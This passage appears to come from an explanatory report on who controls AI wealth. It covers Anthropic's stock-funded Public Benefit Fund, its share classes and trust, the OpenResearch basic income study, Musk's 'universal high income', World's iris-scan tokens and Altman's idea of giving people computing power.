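| 3 | 13% | 9% |
| 5 | 21% | 11% |
| 10 | 41% | 15% |

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offering price. At three times that value, the four points between 9% and 13% amount to $180 billion. (All of the percentages are slightly too high, because each step creates new shares and so enlarges the total. Two full steps from exactly 5% give the fund about 8.7%.)

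Each step requires the share price to close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and to average above it over the ten trading days before the new shares are issued. Anthropic's stock closed at $87.64 on November 23, but Fortune reported that by December 4 it was about 45% above the offering price. That is around $120, within a few dollars of the first milestone. Even if the stock passed the milestone the following week and stayed above it, it could not meet the 90-day condition before about April 2027.

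After that, the board may contribute up to 2%, or nothing. Anthropic compares the plan with the escalating stock awards that technology companies often give their executives, and says it is "directing that equity to the public benefit" instead. Both depend on milestones, but an executive who meets the conditions of such an award normally has a contractual right to the stock, whereas the fund receives stock only if the board agrees.

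### Where the 20% comes from

Anthropic announced that "roughly 20%" of its shares are dedicated to the public good. The new fund supplies only 5%. The rest comes from the co-founders' pledge to donate 80% of their holdings and from a program in which the company matches stock that employees pledge to donate. About half of the staff take part. The company adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving employees and one for each pledged by newer employees.

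The company did not publish a breakdown, but outside estimates allow a rough one. TechCrunch, whose figures Canelakes reports, estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion in stock at $95 a share, and that the company's match would add $53 billion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, valued the co-founders' pledge at $112 billion at the offering price. Putting all of these at $83 a share gives:

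| Part of the total | Value at $83 a share | Approximate share of the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | 4.7% | Held by Anthropic's own subsidiary |
| Employees' pledges | $20 billion | 1.3% | Pledged through a company program |
| Company's match | $46 billion | 3.1% | Issued as employees pledge |
| Co-founders' pledge | $112 billion | 7.5% | Voluntary and revocable |

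These add up to about 17% of the company after the offering. That is a little less than Anthropic's figure, though the employee estimates are loose and Anthropic calculated its figure before it issued new shares to the public. Anthropic recorded $2.1 billion in expenses for the matching program in the first nine months of 2026, about 6% of its operating expenses, according to 日本時事新聞.

The co-founders' pledges are the largest part and the least secure. The S-1 describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent that are not legally binding. The co-founders have not fixed when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. An agreement with the banks that ran the offering also restricts their sales for up to a year. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the staff's gifts will go first to donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money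 for later grants, and American law does not require those accounts to pay out anything in a given year.

If the co-founders keep their word, the sums will still be very large. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work influences many donors in technology, told Pollard that this was "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to act on extreme poverty. In November, Anthropic separately pledged $50 million, outside the fund, for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. The first $500,000 went to recipients including a food bank and a winter shelter.

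### Who votes in Anthropic

As Anthropic prepared to give away stock, it also rearranged its votes. It now has five classes of shares:

| Class | Who holds it | Economic rights | Voting rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | Yes | One vote per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, and the Public Benefit Fund | Same as Class A | None, except where the law requires a vote |
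| F | An LLC belonging to the seven co-founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | A vote on certain limited matters |

(OpenAI also has Class N shares, but they do the reverse, carrying the right to appoint directors.)

The general vote fills three of the board's seven seats, and the co-founders can choose those three directors by themselves because their single Class F share outweighs all the Class A shares together. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no stock in the company, elects the other four. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, notes that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion Class A shares to the public for about $93.5 billion, but the buyers cannot elect a director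 unless the co-founders or the trust agree.

The Class F share also lets the co-founders give away their stock without giving up power. Their pledge of $112 billion implies that they own about $140 billion in stock, or around 9% of the company. If their power came only from that stock, giving away 80% of it would leave them with less than 2% of the company and very little say. Under the new structure, they could give away every share they own, and their LLC would still cast 50.1% of the general vote.

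That percentage is fixed whatever happens to the other shares. If the Class A shares have 10 billion votes, the Class F share has about 10.04 billion. If another 847 million Class A shares are added, the Class F share automatically gains about 850 million votes.

The fund's Class N shares can gain votes when they change hands, because a Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells or transfers it to an unaffiliated third party. An independent charity would get the votes if the fund gave it stock, and the buyers would get them if the fund sold the stock and gave away the cash. But even the fund's whole holding would carry only a few percent of the general vote, and the co-founders would keep their majority.

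While the fund holds the shares, they give it no useful vote. Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own stock or counting it toward a quorum, including when the stock belongs to another corporation that the company controls. The rule is meant to keep directors from using the company's property to stay in office. The fund is an LLC, so a court might have to decide whether the rule's wording covers it. This matters little in practice, because Class N shares have no general vote. It could matter for the votes that the law gives even to non-voting stock, typically on changes that would harm that class in particular.

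### Protection from investors

Anthropic argues that it needs this structure to keep investors from overriding its mission. It created the trust to help balance its goals as a public benefit corporation and meant the trustees to be independent and "financially disinterested", according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported in August that the co-founders' extra votes were meant to insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders. Dario Amodei owned about 2% of Anthropic, one of the smallest stakes for any founder and chief executive taking a company public in recent decades. Mark Zuckerberg, by comparison, has more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of the shares.

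The danger is realistic. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google 13.4%, and both also sell Anthropic computing capacity. With ordinary shares, these two suppliers would have had far more votes than the people running the company. If Anthropic wanted to delay a profitable model for safety reasons, investors with votes could replace the directors who agreed to the delay. Amazon and Google cannot do this because they hold Class N shares. Suppliers still have some leverage through contracts, which set out when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it does not pay its rent, but Zinner points out that having these rights does not show that anyone has used them to press the company.

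The structure also makes the pledge less risky for the mission. Charities that receive the co-founders' stock will probably sell much of it, and without the Class F share each sale would move votes from the co-founders to the market. People who trust the co-founders more than the market will like this arrangement. But it doesn't address the concern that a few people at the top of an AI company have too much power, and protection against that has to come from the trust.

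### Doubts about the trust

The trust can elect and remove four directors, a majority of the board. Most companies give that power only to stockholders. The trustees have no shares whose value they might want to protect. The co-founders hold a majority in the general vote, but that does not let them choose those four directors.

But the trust is not fully independent of Anthropic. Its trustees appoint their own successors, after giving notice to a committee of Anthropic's board, and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. No public body or group of users has a part in choosing them. The trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, according to Weinberg and Pau. One of them, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Such a move is not improper, but a trustee who might later work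 for the company has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. His departure left only three of the five seats filled, though there were four trustees by the time of the prospectus.

Mowshowitz doubts that the trust would win a serious dispute. In his reading of the S-1, the co-founders will largely run Anthropic "indefinitely", and they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company only once enough founders have left. If he is right, the structure formalizes what happened informally at OpenAI in November 2023, when most of the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. Employees could check the founders by refusing to side with them against the trust, but they own stock and work for the founders, so they are not an obvious stand-in for the public. Mowshowitz adds that the trust looks like a good governance body rather than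 an AI safety body, although Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise it wants in trustees.

Secrecy made these questions harder to answer for years. Anthropic published a summary of the trust soon after creating it, and acknowledged that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but did not say how large. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how its author obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware. The charter gave the voting thresholds for changing the trust. The author was mildly reassured to find nothing worse, but remained concerned that the trust might be powerless. Disclosure has since improved because securities law, rather than the trust, required Anthropic to reveal much more about its share classes and how it picks trustees for its public offering.

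### Who chooses what the fund gives

Anthropic's board currently decides what the fund pays out. Once it approves a governance structure for the fund, four managers will decide instead. The first four are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei (his sister and the company's president), their fellow co-founder Jack Clark, and Neil Buddy Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

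Shah's experience is valuable, since his organization works on access to medicine in low- and middle-income countries, but none of the four managers represents the people the fund is supposed to benefit. Shah is the only one who is not a co-founder, and the other three can outvote him if the managers decide by majority vote. His two roles are also awkward to combine, because as a trustee he helps choose the directors who oversee the Amodeis, and as a manager of the fund he would share decisions with them over tens of billions of dollars.

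Experts who spoke to the Associated Press when Anthropic announced the fund mostly wanted more information. Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, welcomed the commitment but warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology billionaires who assumed that success in business made them wise about giving. He recommended supporting effective existing nonprofits, and found the plan too abstract to discuss in detail. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, saw a benefit for investors, who would "know what they're buying", but said Anthropic had not made clear how the donations would work.

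Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a longtime critic of the industry, was harsher. On the day of the announcement, he accused Anthropic of trying to win public favor "while still holding control and resisting disclosure". His complaint about disclosure is now partly out of date, because within five weeks the company disclosed in filings the baseline, the milestone rule and the fund's first managers. The filings did not include the beneficiaries, a schedule of payments or the rules that will bind the managers, and Anthropic says it will share more about the fund's governance in the coming months. His complaint about control is now easier to support, because the same filings revealed the Class F share.

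### Musk's gift of SpaceX stock

Elon Musk also made a gift of company stock in October 2026, giving SpaceX shares for American children. SpaceX now competes with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI. Before it went public in June, it adopted two classes of stock and gave Musk supervoting shares, which carry more votes each than ordinary ones. A founder with supervoting shares can give away a large amount of ordinary stock and lose comparatively little power.

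The children have even less say over the company than an adult stockholder, because an adult or an institution normally manages a child's investments and casts any votes that come with them. But a gift of this kind can give its recipients more control over the money than Anthropic's fund does. If the stock or the money from it ends up in a child's own name, that child will eventually be able to decide how to spend it. Anthropic's managers can change which group of people the fund helps, and nobody outside the company yet has a right to any of its money.

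## Cash payments and the basic income study Altman funded

Cash gives people more freedom than a fund managed by someone else because they can decide how to use it. For years, cash payments were the technology industry's best-known answer to job losses from AI. Altman went further than most supporters of the idea by helping to pay for a large experiment, which measured what low-income Americans did with an extra $1,000 a month, including whether they became more politically active.

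### What counts as a basic income

Many programs called basic income are not a universal basic income, because they exclude some people or attach conditions. A targeted payment, often called a "guaranteed income" in American pilot programs, goes only to a chosen group, usually people with low incomes. A negative income tax pays the most to people who earn nothing and pays less as earnings rise. A dividend pays out part of the returns on an asset, so the amount changes from year to year. Alaska's dividend, paid from a fund built on oil money, was $1,606 per resident in 2019.

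The table compares yearly payments to three adults. The $12,000 amount and the cut-offs are only examples.

| Scheme | Earns nothing | Earns $20,000 | Earns $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBI of $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Payment targeted at people earning under $30,000 | $12,000 | $12,000 | $0 |
| Negative income tax that falls by 50 cents per dollar earned | $12,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
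| Dividend at Alaska's 2019 rate | $1,606 | $1,606 | $1,606 |

But the person earning $60,000 might pay more than $12,000 in extra tax to fund the UBI, so a UBI and a negative income tax can leave people with similar incomes after tax.

The study Altman funded tested a targeted payment, but like a UBI, the payment did not shrink when recipients earned more.

### From Y Combinator to OpenResearch

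In January 2016 Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, announced that the company's research arm would fund a long-term study of basic income. He wanted the study because he expected technology to eliminate many jobs while creating enough wealth to support the people who had held them. Elizabeth Rhodes, who became the study's research director, recalled on the podcast Why Is This Happening? that nobody else was running such a study in the United States at the time. The research arm later became a separate nonprofit, OpenResearch.

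Payments to recipients alone totaled $36 million. The project raised about $60 million, including $14 million from Altman, according to 2024 press reports. The National Science Foundation, a US government agency, also helped fund the research. There is little evidence that Altman's money biased the findings. He had publicly supported basic income, but the results disappointed many other supporters. University economists did much of the analysis and had registered their plans in advance.

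Two nonprofits made the payments, one in and around Dallas and the other in and around Chicago. Participants were aged 21 to 40, with household incomes of at most three times the federal poverty line. Their households had earned about $29,900 on average in 2019, so payments of $12,000 a year equaled about 40% of that income.

The researchers recruited 3,000 people with an offer of "$50 or more" a month. After everyone had enrolled, they chose 1,000 at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023. The other 2,000 continued to get $50 a month, mainly so that they would keep answering surveys. In many earlier experiments, people in the control group received nothing and dropped out, which made the two groups hard to compare. In this study, about 96% of participants answered the last main survey.

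The team also worked to keep people from losing their existing benefits because of the cash gift. In Illinois, this required a new state law. The nonprofits excluded people in subsidized housing and those receiving certain disability payments, because the extra income could have made them lose that support.

### Work and earnings

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024; revised January 2026) estimates that the payments lowered recipients' employment by 4.1 percentage points and their working time by one to two hours a week. By the same estimates, recipients' own income, excluding the payments, fell by about $1,800 a year, or roughly 5%, relative to what it would otherwise have been. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

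The estimated 4.1-point drop in employment combines surveys with records that employers file with the state. The drop was 2.3 points in the surveys alone and 6.6 in the records. The records miss some gig and contract work, while people answering surveys may forget or misreport.

The researchers estimated that recipients' households lost around $3,200 a year in other income. Recipients got $11,400 a year more than the control group, so their households were still about $8,200 a year better off. The other $3,200 replaced income they gave up to have some more free time.

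The study found little evidence that the payments helped workers find better jobs, retrain or start businesses, as some supporters of basic income hope. Recipients became more interested in starting a business, but the researchers could not detect an increase in the number who did. They also found no significant effect on education, though people in their twenties may have studied a little more. Job quality did not improve on an index of 35 measures, and the results rule out an average wage gain of more than 58 cents an hour. Vivalt and colleagues do not treat the lost work as pure waste, since the recipients' choices showed that they valued the time.

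Other reviews of American pilots disagree about how cash affects employment. *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), from the Economic Security Project, which advocates cash programs, drew on more than 40 pilots and concluded that cash strengthens employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, covered 122 pilots. It found that employment rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 trials but fell by 3.2 points in the four largest.

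Part of the disagreement comes from what each pilot compares. The advocates' review includes studies without random assignment and accounts by participants. In the OpenResearch study, the share of recipients with jobs rose from 58% at the start to about 72% in later surveys. The control group's employment rose to 74%, because the economy was recovering from the pandemic. Without a control group, the recipients' gain would have looked like an effect of the payments. The large trials with control groups deserve the most weight, and they point to a modest reduction in work.

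### Spending, health and children

Recipients spent most of the money and built very little lasting wealth. Bartik, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Consumption and Household Balance Sheets* that measured spending rose by at least $300 a month, with the largest increases for housing, food and cars. The true rise was probably well above $300, because people tend to leave purchases out of surveys. Savings and other financial assets may have grown modestly, but debt grew too, for example because some recipients could now get a car loan, and the effect on net worth was close to zero. Credit scores improved, while bankruptcies and missed payments did not change.

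*Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reported large reductions in stress and large improvements in food security, but both effects faded quickly. By the second year the researchers could rule out even very small gains in mental health. Recipients used hospitals and emergency rooms more and spent about $20 a month more on medical care, but neither surveys nor blood tests showed better physical health. The share of people reporting a disability was about four percentage points higher among recipients than in the control group. This could mean that recipients' health was worse, or that they had seen a doctor and received a diagnosis.

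Parents spent more on their children and supervised them more closely. They also reported more developmental difficulties and stress in their children, possibly because they were watching more carefully. *New Research*, Miller's summary of the later papers, reports no meaningful effect on most educational outcomes in school records.

The payments may still have helped some participants a great deal, because a study that averages over a thousand people with different needs can miss large benefits to a few of them. Rhodes and her colleagues interviewed 156 participants about every six months, and she said that none of them thought the money had been bad for them. One woman could not afford a funeral for her father, who had just died of COVID. Another participant had finished cosmetology school but lacked the money for a license. However, the typical recipient did not end up with savings or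 property that would keep producing income after the payments stopped.

### Whether cash gives people more political voice

Americans with higher incomes vote more. If the money itself causes this, a basic income would give poorer people more weight in politics, and perhaps more influence over how governments treat AI companies. Under what political scientists call the resource model, people with more time and money should take part in politics more, because taking part requires both. *How Basic Income Could Restore Voting Rights to Poor Americans* (2018), published by BIEN, an international network of basic income supporters, uses the author's mother as an example. With a basic income, she could cut back on her part-time cleaning work around an election and spend the time learning about the candidates or making calls for a campaign.

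The OpenResearch experiment gave people both. In *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found no effect on participation. They used official records of registration and voting, which are more reliable than asking people whether they voted. David Broockman, a political scientist at Berkeley, described the result on the podcast as a "pretty precise zero effect on voter turnout".

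The precision matters because a small or noisy study can miss a real effect. The researchers looked at how much more often richer people vote. If income caused that difference, an extra $12,000 a year should have raised turnout by a predictable amount, and the experiment was precise enough to rule out an effect that large. Recipients also did not follow political news more or know more about politics.

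The payments also did not change most of the recipients' opinions, including their trust in government, their support for democracy, and their views on taxes, job guarantees and the gap between rich and poor. Recipients did not become more favorable to cash programs, even while benefiting from one. In interviews, some worried that other people would misuse the money, often thinking of a particular acquaintance, or doubted that a government could run the program as smoothly as the nonprofits had. Cash ranked below cheaper healthcare, education and housing among the policies that participants thought would help them most.

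A few attitudes shifted. Recipients rated their own racial group and other groups about two points higher on a 100-point scale, and felt somewhat warmer toward their state's governor. The researchers suspect "mood misattribution", meaning that people in a better mood think more kindly of everyone, including politicians who did nothing to improve it. Weaker evidence suggests that recipients came to value work more and to favor work requirements for government benefits. These answers may have been sincere, or recipients may have wanted to show the interviewer that they were not lazy.

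Interviews reported in OpenResearch's *Key Findings* help explain why the payments made so little difference to political participation. Almost all recipients said the money had not changed how much they took part. People who avoided politics talked about anger, disillusionment and not knowing enough. One woman became more active because a friend she had met while volunteering at a health clinic took her to political events.

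An experiment in Finland had a different result. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, which they kept even if they found work or stopped looking. *Policy feedback and voter turnout* (Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen, 2024) compared them with about 173,000 people on ordinary unemployment benefits. Turnout in municipal elections was about 3 percentage points higher among the recipients than the comparison group's 36%. It rose by 6 to 8 points among people who vote only sometimes, and the effect lasted into national elections after the payments had ended.

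But most of the Finnish recipients did not have more money. The basic income was worth about the same as the benefit it replaced, so only those who found jobs came out ahead, and their turnout did not rise. The increase came from people who stayed unemployed. They had stopped having to prove to officials that they deserved support, and survey evidence suggests that they came to trust the political system more and to feel that it listened to them. (The comparison between those who did and did not find jobs is less secure than the main result, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.)

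The two experiments suggest that the source and terms of a payment can affect participation more than the amount. The American participants knew that their money did not come from the government. The conclusion is tentative because the two countries differ in many other ways, including Finland's automatic voter registration and lower stigma around welfare. Money may also have a small effect of its own. *The Causal Effect of Affluence on Voter Turnout*, a study of Norwegian lottery winners, found that a win in the years just before an election raised turnout by 1.6 to 1.9 points, a small part of the turnout gap between rich and poor.

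This counts against the idea that AI companies can give people a voice by giving them money. Cash directly from a company or its founder would resemble the OpenResearch gift, which had no effect on voting. A public program that treated its recipients with respect might raise turnout a little. The new voters would influence a government, which would still have to decide whether to use its power over the companies.

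### What three years of private money cannot show

Recipients knew the payments would end after three years, so they had to plan for losing the money. Someone with a secure income for life might be more willing to quit a job, move to another city or train for a new career. Recipients looked harder for work in the final year, which suggests that the approaching deadline affected them. A permanent payment could therefore reduce work more than this one did. It could also produce benefits that take longer than three years to appear, especially for children.

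In their spending, though, recipients did not treat the money as temporary. Under the standard economic theory of saving, they would have spread it over the rest of their lives and spent only about $95 more a month during the study. They spent several times that, as they might with a regular income.

One thousand recipients are also too few to change prices or wages. If everyone in Dallas received $1,000 a month, landlords might raise rents, and employers might have to offer more to fill unpleasant jobs. The experiment could not detect either effect, or show what happens when a whole population has the same right to a payment and can organize to defend it.

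The American economy still needed the study's participants, which is the largest difference from the future that AI executives describe. Most participants had jobs and received the payment on top of their wages, and those without jobs could go back to work. Amodei wrote in his January essay that he fears citizens will lose their leverage once the economy can run without them. The study offers little evidence about a society in which most people live on a government check and have nothing else to bargain with.

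### The power to refuse

Some philosophers defend basic income on grounds that do not depend on voting. A person without savings has to take almost any job on offer. If that person had enough to live on without working, employers would have to offer something better. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs argued in his 1995 book *Real Freedom for All* that freedom requires the means to do what one might want to do, as well as legal permission. He favored the highest unconditional income a society could sustain. It would let people turn down bad jobs and take poorly paid ones they found worthwhile.

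Karl Widerquist, an American philosopher and economist, argues that people who own nothing cannot support themselves independently, because nearly all land and other resources already belong to somebody. They must serve those who own property, which in his view makes their work forced, even though they may choose among employers. An unconditional income would give them what he calls the power to say no, but only if they can live on the money and nobody can take it away because of what they refuse.

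The OpenResearch results support the first part of this argument better than the second. Some recipients refused work, or at least waited longer to take it. Recipients' average spell without a job lasted 0.8 months longer than the control group's 7.8 months. More of them had recently applied for work, but they sent fewer applications. Yet they did not end up with better jobs. One possible reason is that the payment of $12,000 a year fell short of Widerquist's standard, since it was below the 2023 poverty line of $14,580 for a person living alone. Another is that too few people received it. An employer who loses one applicant can usually find another, so conditions may improve only when a large share of the workforce can turn down work.

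A more basic objection, specific to AI companies, is that refusing work puts pressure on an employer only if the employer needs the worker. If AI can do the job, the company loses nothing when people stay home, and it may prefer that they do. Basic income would then protect people from having to accept degrading work, which is valuable, but would give them no power over the company. People also can't avoid an AI system that their bank or government relies on by declining a job.

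Defenders can reply that the change will take time. While AI companies and their customers still depend on human workers, a basic income would let those workers strike or speak publicly about dangerous practices with less fear of losing everything. OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023 how much employees can do by threatening to leave. But their threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs, and few people in other occupations have such an offer. A basic income would give ordinary workers a weaker form of the same power.

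### Musk's universal high income

Musk proposes a far more generous payment. McGlauflin and Abrams (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs*, reported that he was using the phrase "universal high income" by November 2023, more than two years before his April 2026 post calling for federal checks. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"*, the idea is that robots and AI would produce so much that costs would fall and everyone could afford to live well.

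The reasoning behind his claim about inflation is that average prices depend on how much money people spend and how many goods there are to buy. If the checks raise total spending by 50% while machines double output, the average price falls to three quarters of its former level (1.5 divided by 2). So large payments need not cause inflation if production grows faster than spending.

But some prices could rise even if the average price did not. Robots can make more cars and perhaps more houses, but they cannot make more land in central London, and people with larger checks would bid up the price of whatever stayed scarce. Prices would also rise if the checks went out before the extra goods existed. Widerquist, who supports basic income, calls the inflation forecast possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking" in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026).

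Whether the government could afford such payments depends largely on that forecast. Paying $12,000 a year to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would take about $3.2 trillion. Musk's post named no amount, but if "high" meant $60,000, the total would be around $16 trillion, more than half of the country's current annual output. Sanjeev Sanyal, an Indian economist quoted in Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs 'universal high income' to combat AI job losses*, said that it would "bankrupt any government that attempts it". He also expects AI to create new jobs, as earlier technologies did. Sanyal is right about the cost in today's economy, but Musk's plan depends on an economy several times larger.

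In that larger economy, the federal government would send the checks and decide their size. Recipients could vote for or against the politicians who make that decision, but they would have no comparable say over the machines. Musk would still own the companies that build many of them.

### World and the iris scan

Altman has also tried to build a private system that could pay people directly. He founded Worldcoin in 2019 with Alex Blania and Max Novendstern. The project launched in July 2023 and changed its name to World in 2024. To join, a person looks into a metal sphere called the Orb, which photographs their eyes. Software turns the pattern of each iris into a numerical code and checks that the person has not enrolled before. Those who pass can claim the project's cryptocurrency, WLD, in countries where it is available.

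The iris scan is a way to stop people from collecting more than once, which any program that pays everyone in the world each month has to do. AI makes fake identities easier to create, and many poor people have no official documents to prove who they are. When World launched, Altman and Blania wrote that it might eventually lead to a UBI funded by AI.

So far the tokens have been a poor substitute for an income. They give holders no share in OpenAI, and their value depends on what traders will pay. New users at the launch could claim 25 tokens, then worth about $50. Those tokens would have sold for more than $275 at the peak in March 2024 and less than $25 at times in 2025.

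World's organizers decide where to put Orbs, who qualifies and how many tokens each person gets. People in the United States could not claim tokens until May 2025, because the organizers were wary of American regulators. People who distrust the scan, or whose enrollment fails, have no vote on the rules. Weeks warns in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that private schemes like this risk replacing democratic citizenship with dependence on companies, and argues for public legislation and progressive taxes instead.

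Governments have restrained World. Kenya suspended its enrollments in August 2023, Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop collecting iris data in March 2024, and Brazil's authority barred it from paying people for scans in January 2025. These orders protected people who might have given up biometric data because they needed the money. Such orders would be harder to issue in a country where millions of people relied on the tokens to buy food, since stopping the company would also stop the payments. A public UBI can also exclude people unfairly, but citizens can challenge a government in court or vote it out.

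### Altman's change of mind

By 2026 Altman had lost some of his confidence in cash payments. The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years* reports that he said so in an April 30 interview with Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic. Altman still thought a fixed payment could be useful, but he expected AI to upset the balance between labor and capital, and said society would then need "a collective alignment around shared gains". In remarks that Weeks quotes, he said a fixed payment "does not get at what we're really going to need", and suggested collective ownership of computing power, company stock or something else.

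Altman gave a more personal reason in another interview. According to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman explains how people will generate wealth if AI does everything*, he doubted that monthly checks alone would be good for people. He would want "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates", so that he felt part of something that grew in value. The OpenResearch findings fit this doubt in one respect, because recipients' well-being improved in the first year and then returned to the control group's level. But the study did not compare cash with ownership, so it cannot show that people would be happier with shares.

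His point about fixed payments is stronger. A payment of $12,000 a year equals about 14% of American output per person today. If AI multiplied output by five and the payment stayed the same, it would equal less than 3%, and the owners of the machines would get most of the gain. Legislators could avoid this by tying the payment to national income or to the profits of AI companies, which would make it more like a dividend. Recipients would share in the growth without owning anything, but a later government could cut the payment.

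## A share of computing power instead of cash

Two years before Altman said that fixed cash payments would not be enough, he suggested giving people computing power instead. AI companies usually charge for their models by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. An English word is usually one or two tokens.

### From a slice of GPT-7 to a trillion tokens

Altman raised the idea in May 2024 on the All-In podcast, after the hosts asked about jobs and his basic income study. According to Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, he wondered whether the future might look "more like universal basic compute than universal basic income". Instead of dollars, everyone would get a share of the capacity of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model, so that "you own like part of the productivity". They could use their share, resell it or donate it to cancer research. He was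 thinking aloud, and the hosts soon moved on to his dismissal from OpenAI. TechSpot noted that he gave no further detail.

In *Three Observations*, an essay from February 2025, Altman worried that the balance of power between capital and labor could "easily get messed up". He was open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget", but thought making AI as cheap as possible might have the same effect.

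That July, Altman described two possible futures to the comedian Theo Von. In one, powerful AI is free and makes everyone far more productive. In the other, most of the value goes to the few companies that own the AI, and people demand a new economic model. *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild* (Harvey, 2025) recounts his "crazy idea" for the second case. The world would divide part of its AI capacity equally among all eight billion people, who could use, sell or pool their portions. Rude Vulture quotes him as saying, "Everybody gets one trillion tokens." He called the result "universal basic wealth".

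By 2026 Altman sounded less sure of any particular scheme. At a BlackRock summit in March he acknowledged that AI was upsetting the balance between labor and capital and that there was no agreed answer, according to *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The collective ownership he suggested in April is quite different from the individual slices of his 2024 version, which people could sell whenever they liked, because a group has to agree on who manages what it owns.

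### Four things the phrase could mean

A share of computing power could mean a right to use a service, a claim on capacity that the holder can sell, part-ownership of the chips and datacenters, or a say in how the model behaves. At a concert hall, the equivalents would be a free seat in your name, a ticket you can resell, a share of the building, and a vote on the program.

Altman plainly offers the use of a service. In June 2026 he and Pachocki wrote that OpenAI wants to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI", which could just mean a free account. His 2024 and 2025 versions go further and make the computing capacity tradable, but in them he doesn't specify whether unused tokens would expire, which models they could be used on, or who would have to honor them.

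He is vaguer about whether people would own the hardware. "Part of the productivity" refers to what the machines produce, which a person can have a claim on without owning any machine. His April 2026 remark about collective ownership of computing power comes closest, though he mentioned company stock as one of the alternatives.

OpenAI has treated tokens and ownership as different things. According to Elon Musk Podcast's *OpenAI trades tokens for startup equity*, in 2026 Altman offered every startup in a Y Combinator class $2 million worth of tokens for computing power in exchange for giving OpenAI equity.

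None of the versions gives recipients a say in how the model behaves. About ten minutes before Altman mentioned universal basic compute on All-In, he discussed a document that sets out how OpenAI's models should act and said the subject needed "a lot more input", but he did not connect the two. In August 2026 he said that people should "deeply control the future", which SiliconANGLE took to mean that social choices should steer AI. He could support either that kind of control or the distribution of tokens without supporting the other.

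### What an allotment would be worth

Suppose each person gets 1 billion tokens a year from GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's model for everyday work. In November 2026 the company's price list, OpenAI's *Flagship models*, gave a standard rate of $2 per million tokens that the model reads and $10 per million that it writes. If the model reads four tokens for each one it writes, the average price is $3.60 per million, and the allotment is worth $3,600 a year. Suppose also that a typical task takes 2 million tokens, and that recipients can resell at the list price. (The example ignores discounts, including one of 95% on text that the model has recently processed.)

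| | Starting price | Price falls by 90% | Price rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $3.60 | $0.36 | $36 |
| Tasks the allotment covers | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Income from reselling it all | $3,600 | $360 | $36,000 |
| Tasks that $3,600 in cash would buy | 500 | 5,000 | 50 |

After the price cut, people who use their tokens can still do 500 tasks, but people who sell them lose 90% of their income. Someone with $3,600 in cash does better than either, because the money now buys 5,000 tasks. The allotment beats cash only when the price goes up, so it works as insurance against expensive computing but does poorly as an income that grows with progress in AI.

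Even the 500 tasks may become less useful for earning a living. A recipient who uses the tokens to write market reports for clients will face competitors who can now produce the same reports for a tenth of the cost, and the price of reports will probably fall too.

Altman expects the cost of a given level of AI to fall about tenfold, or 90%, every 12 months. He gives this figure in *Three Observations*, and The AI Corner quotes him repeating it in 2026. At that rate, the resale income would be $360 after one year and $36 after two.

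This decline applies to a fixed level of ability, so it matters a great deal which model the tokens buy. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol had the same standard price per token, according to the price list and OpenAI's rate card. An allotment that always bought the newest Sol would have kept its resale price across those versions. It would also have become more useful. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new models do better on demanding tasks "with fewer output tokens". An allotment good for only one old model would lose most of its value, and then the rest when the company retired the model.

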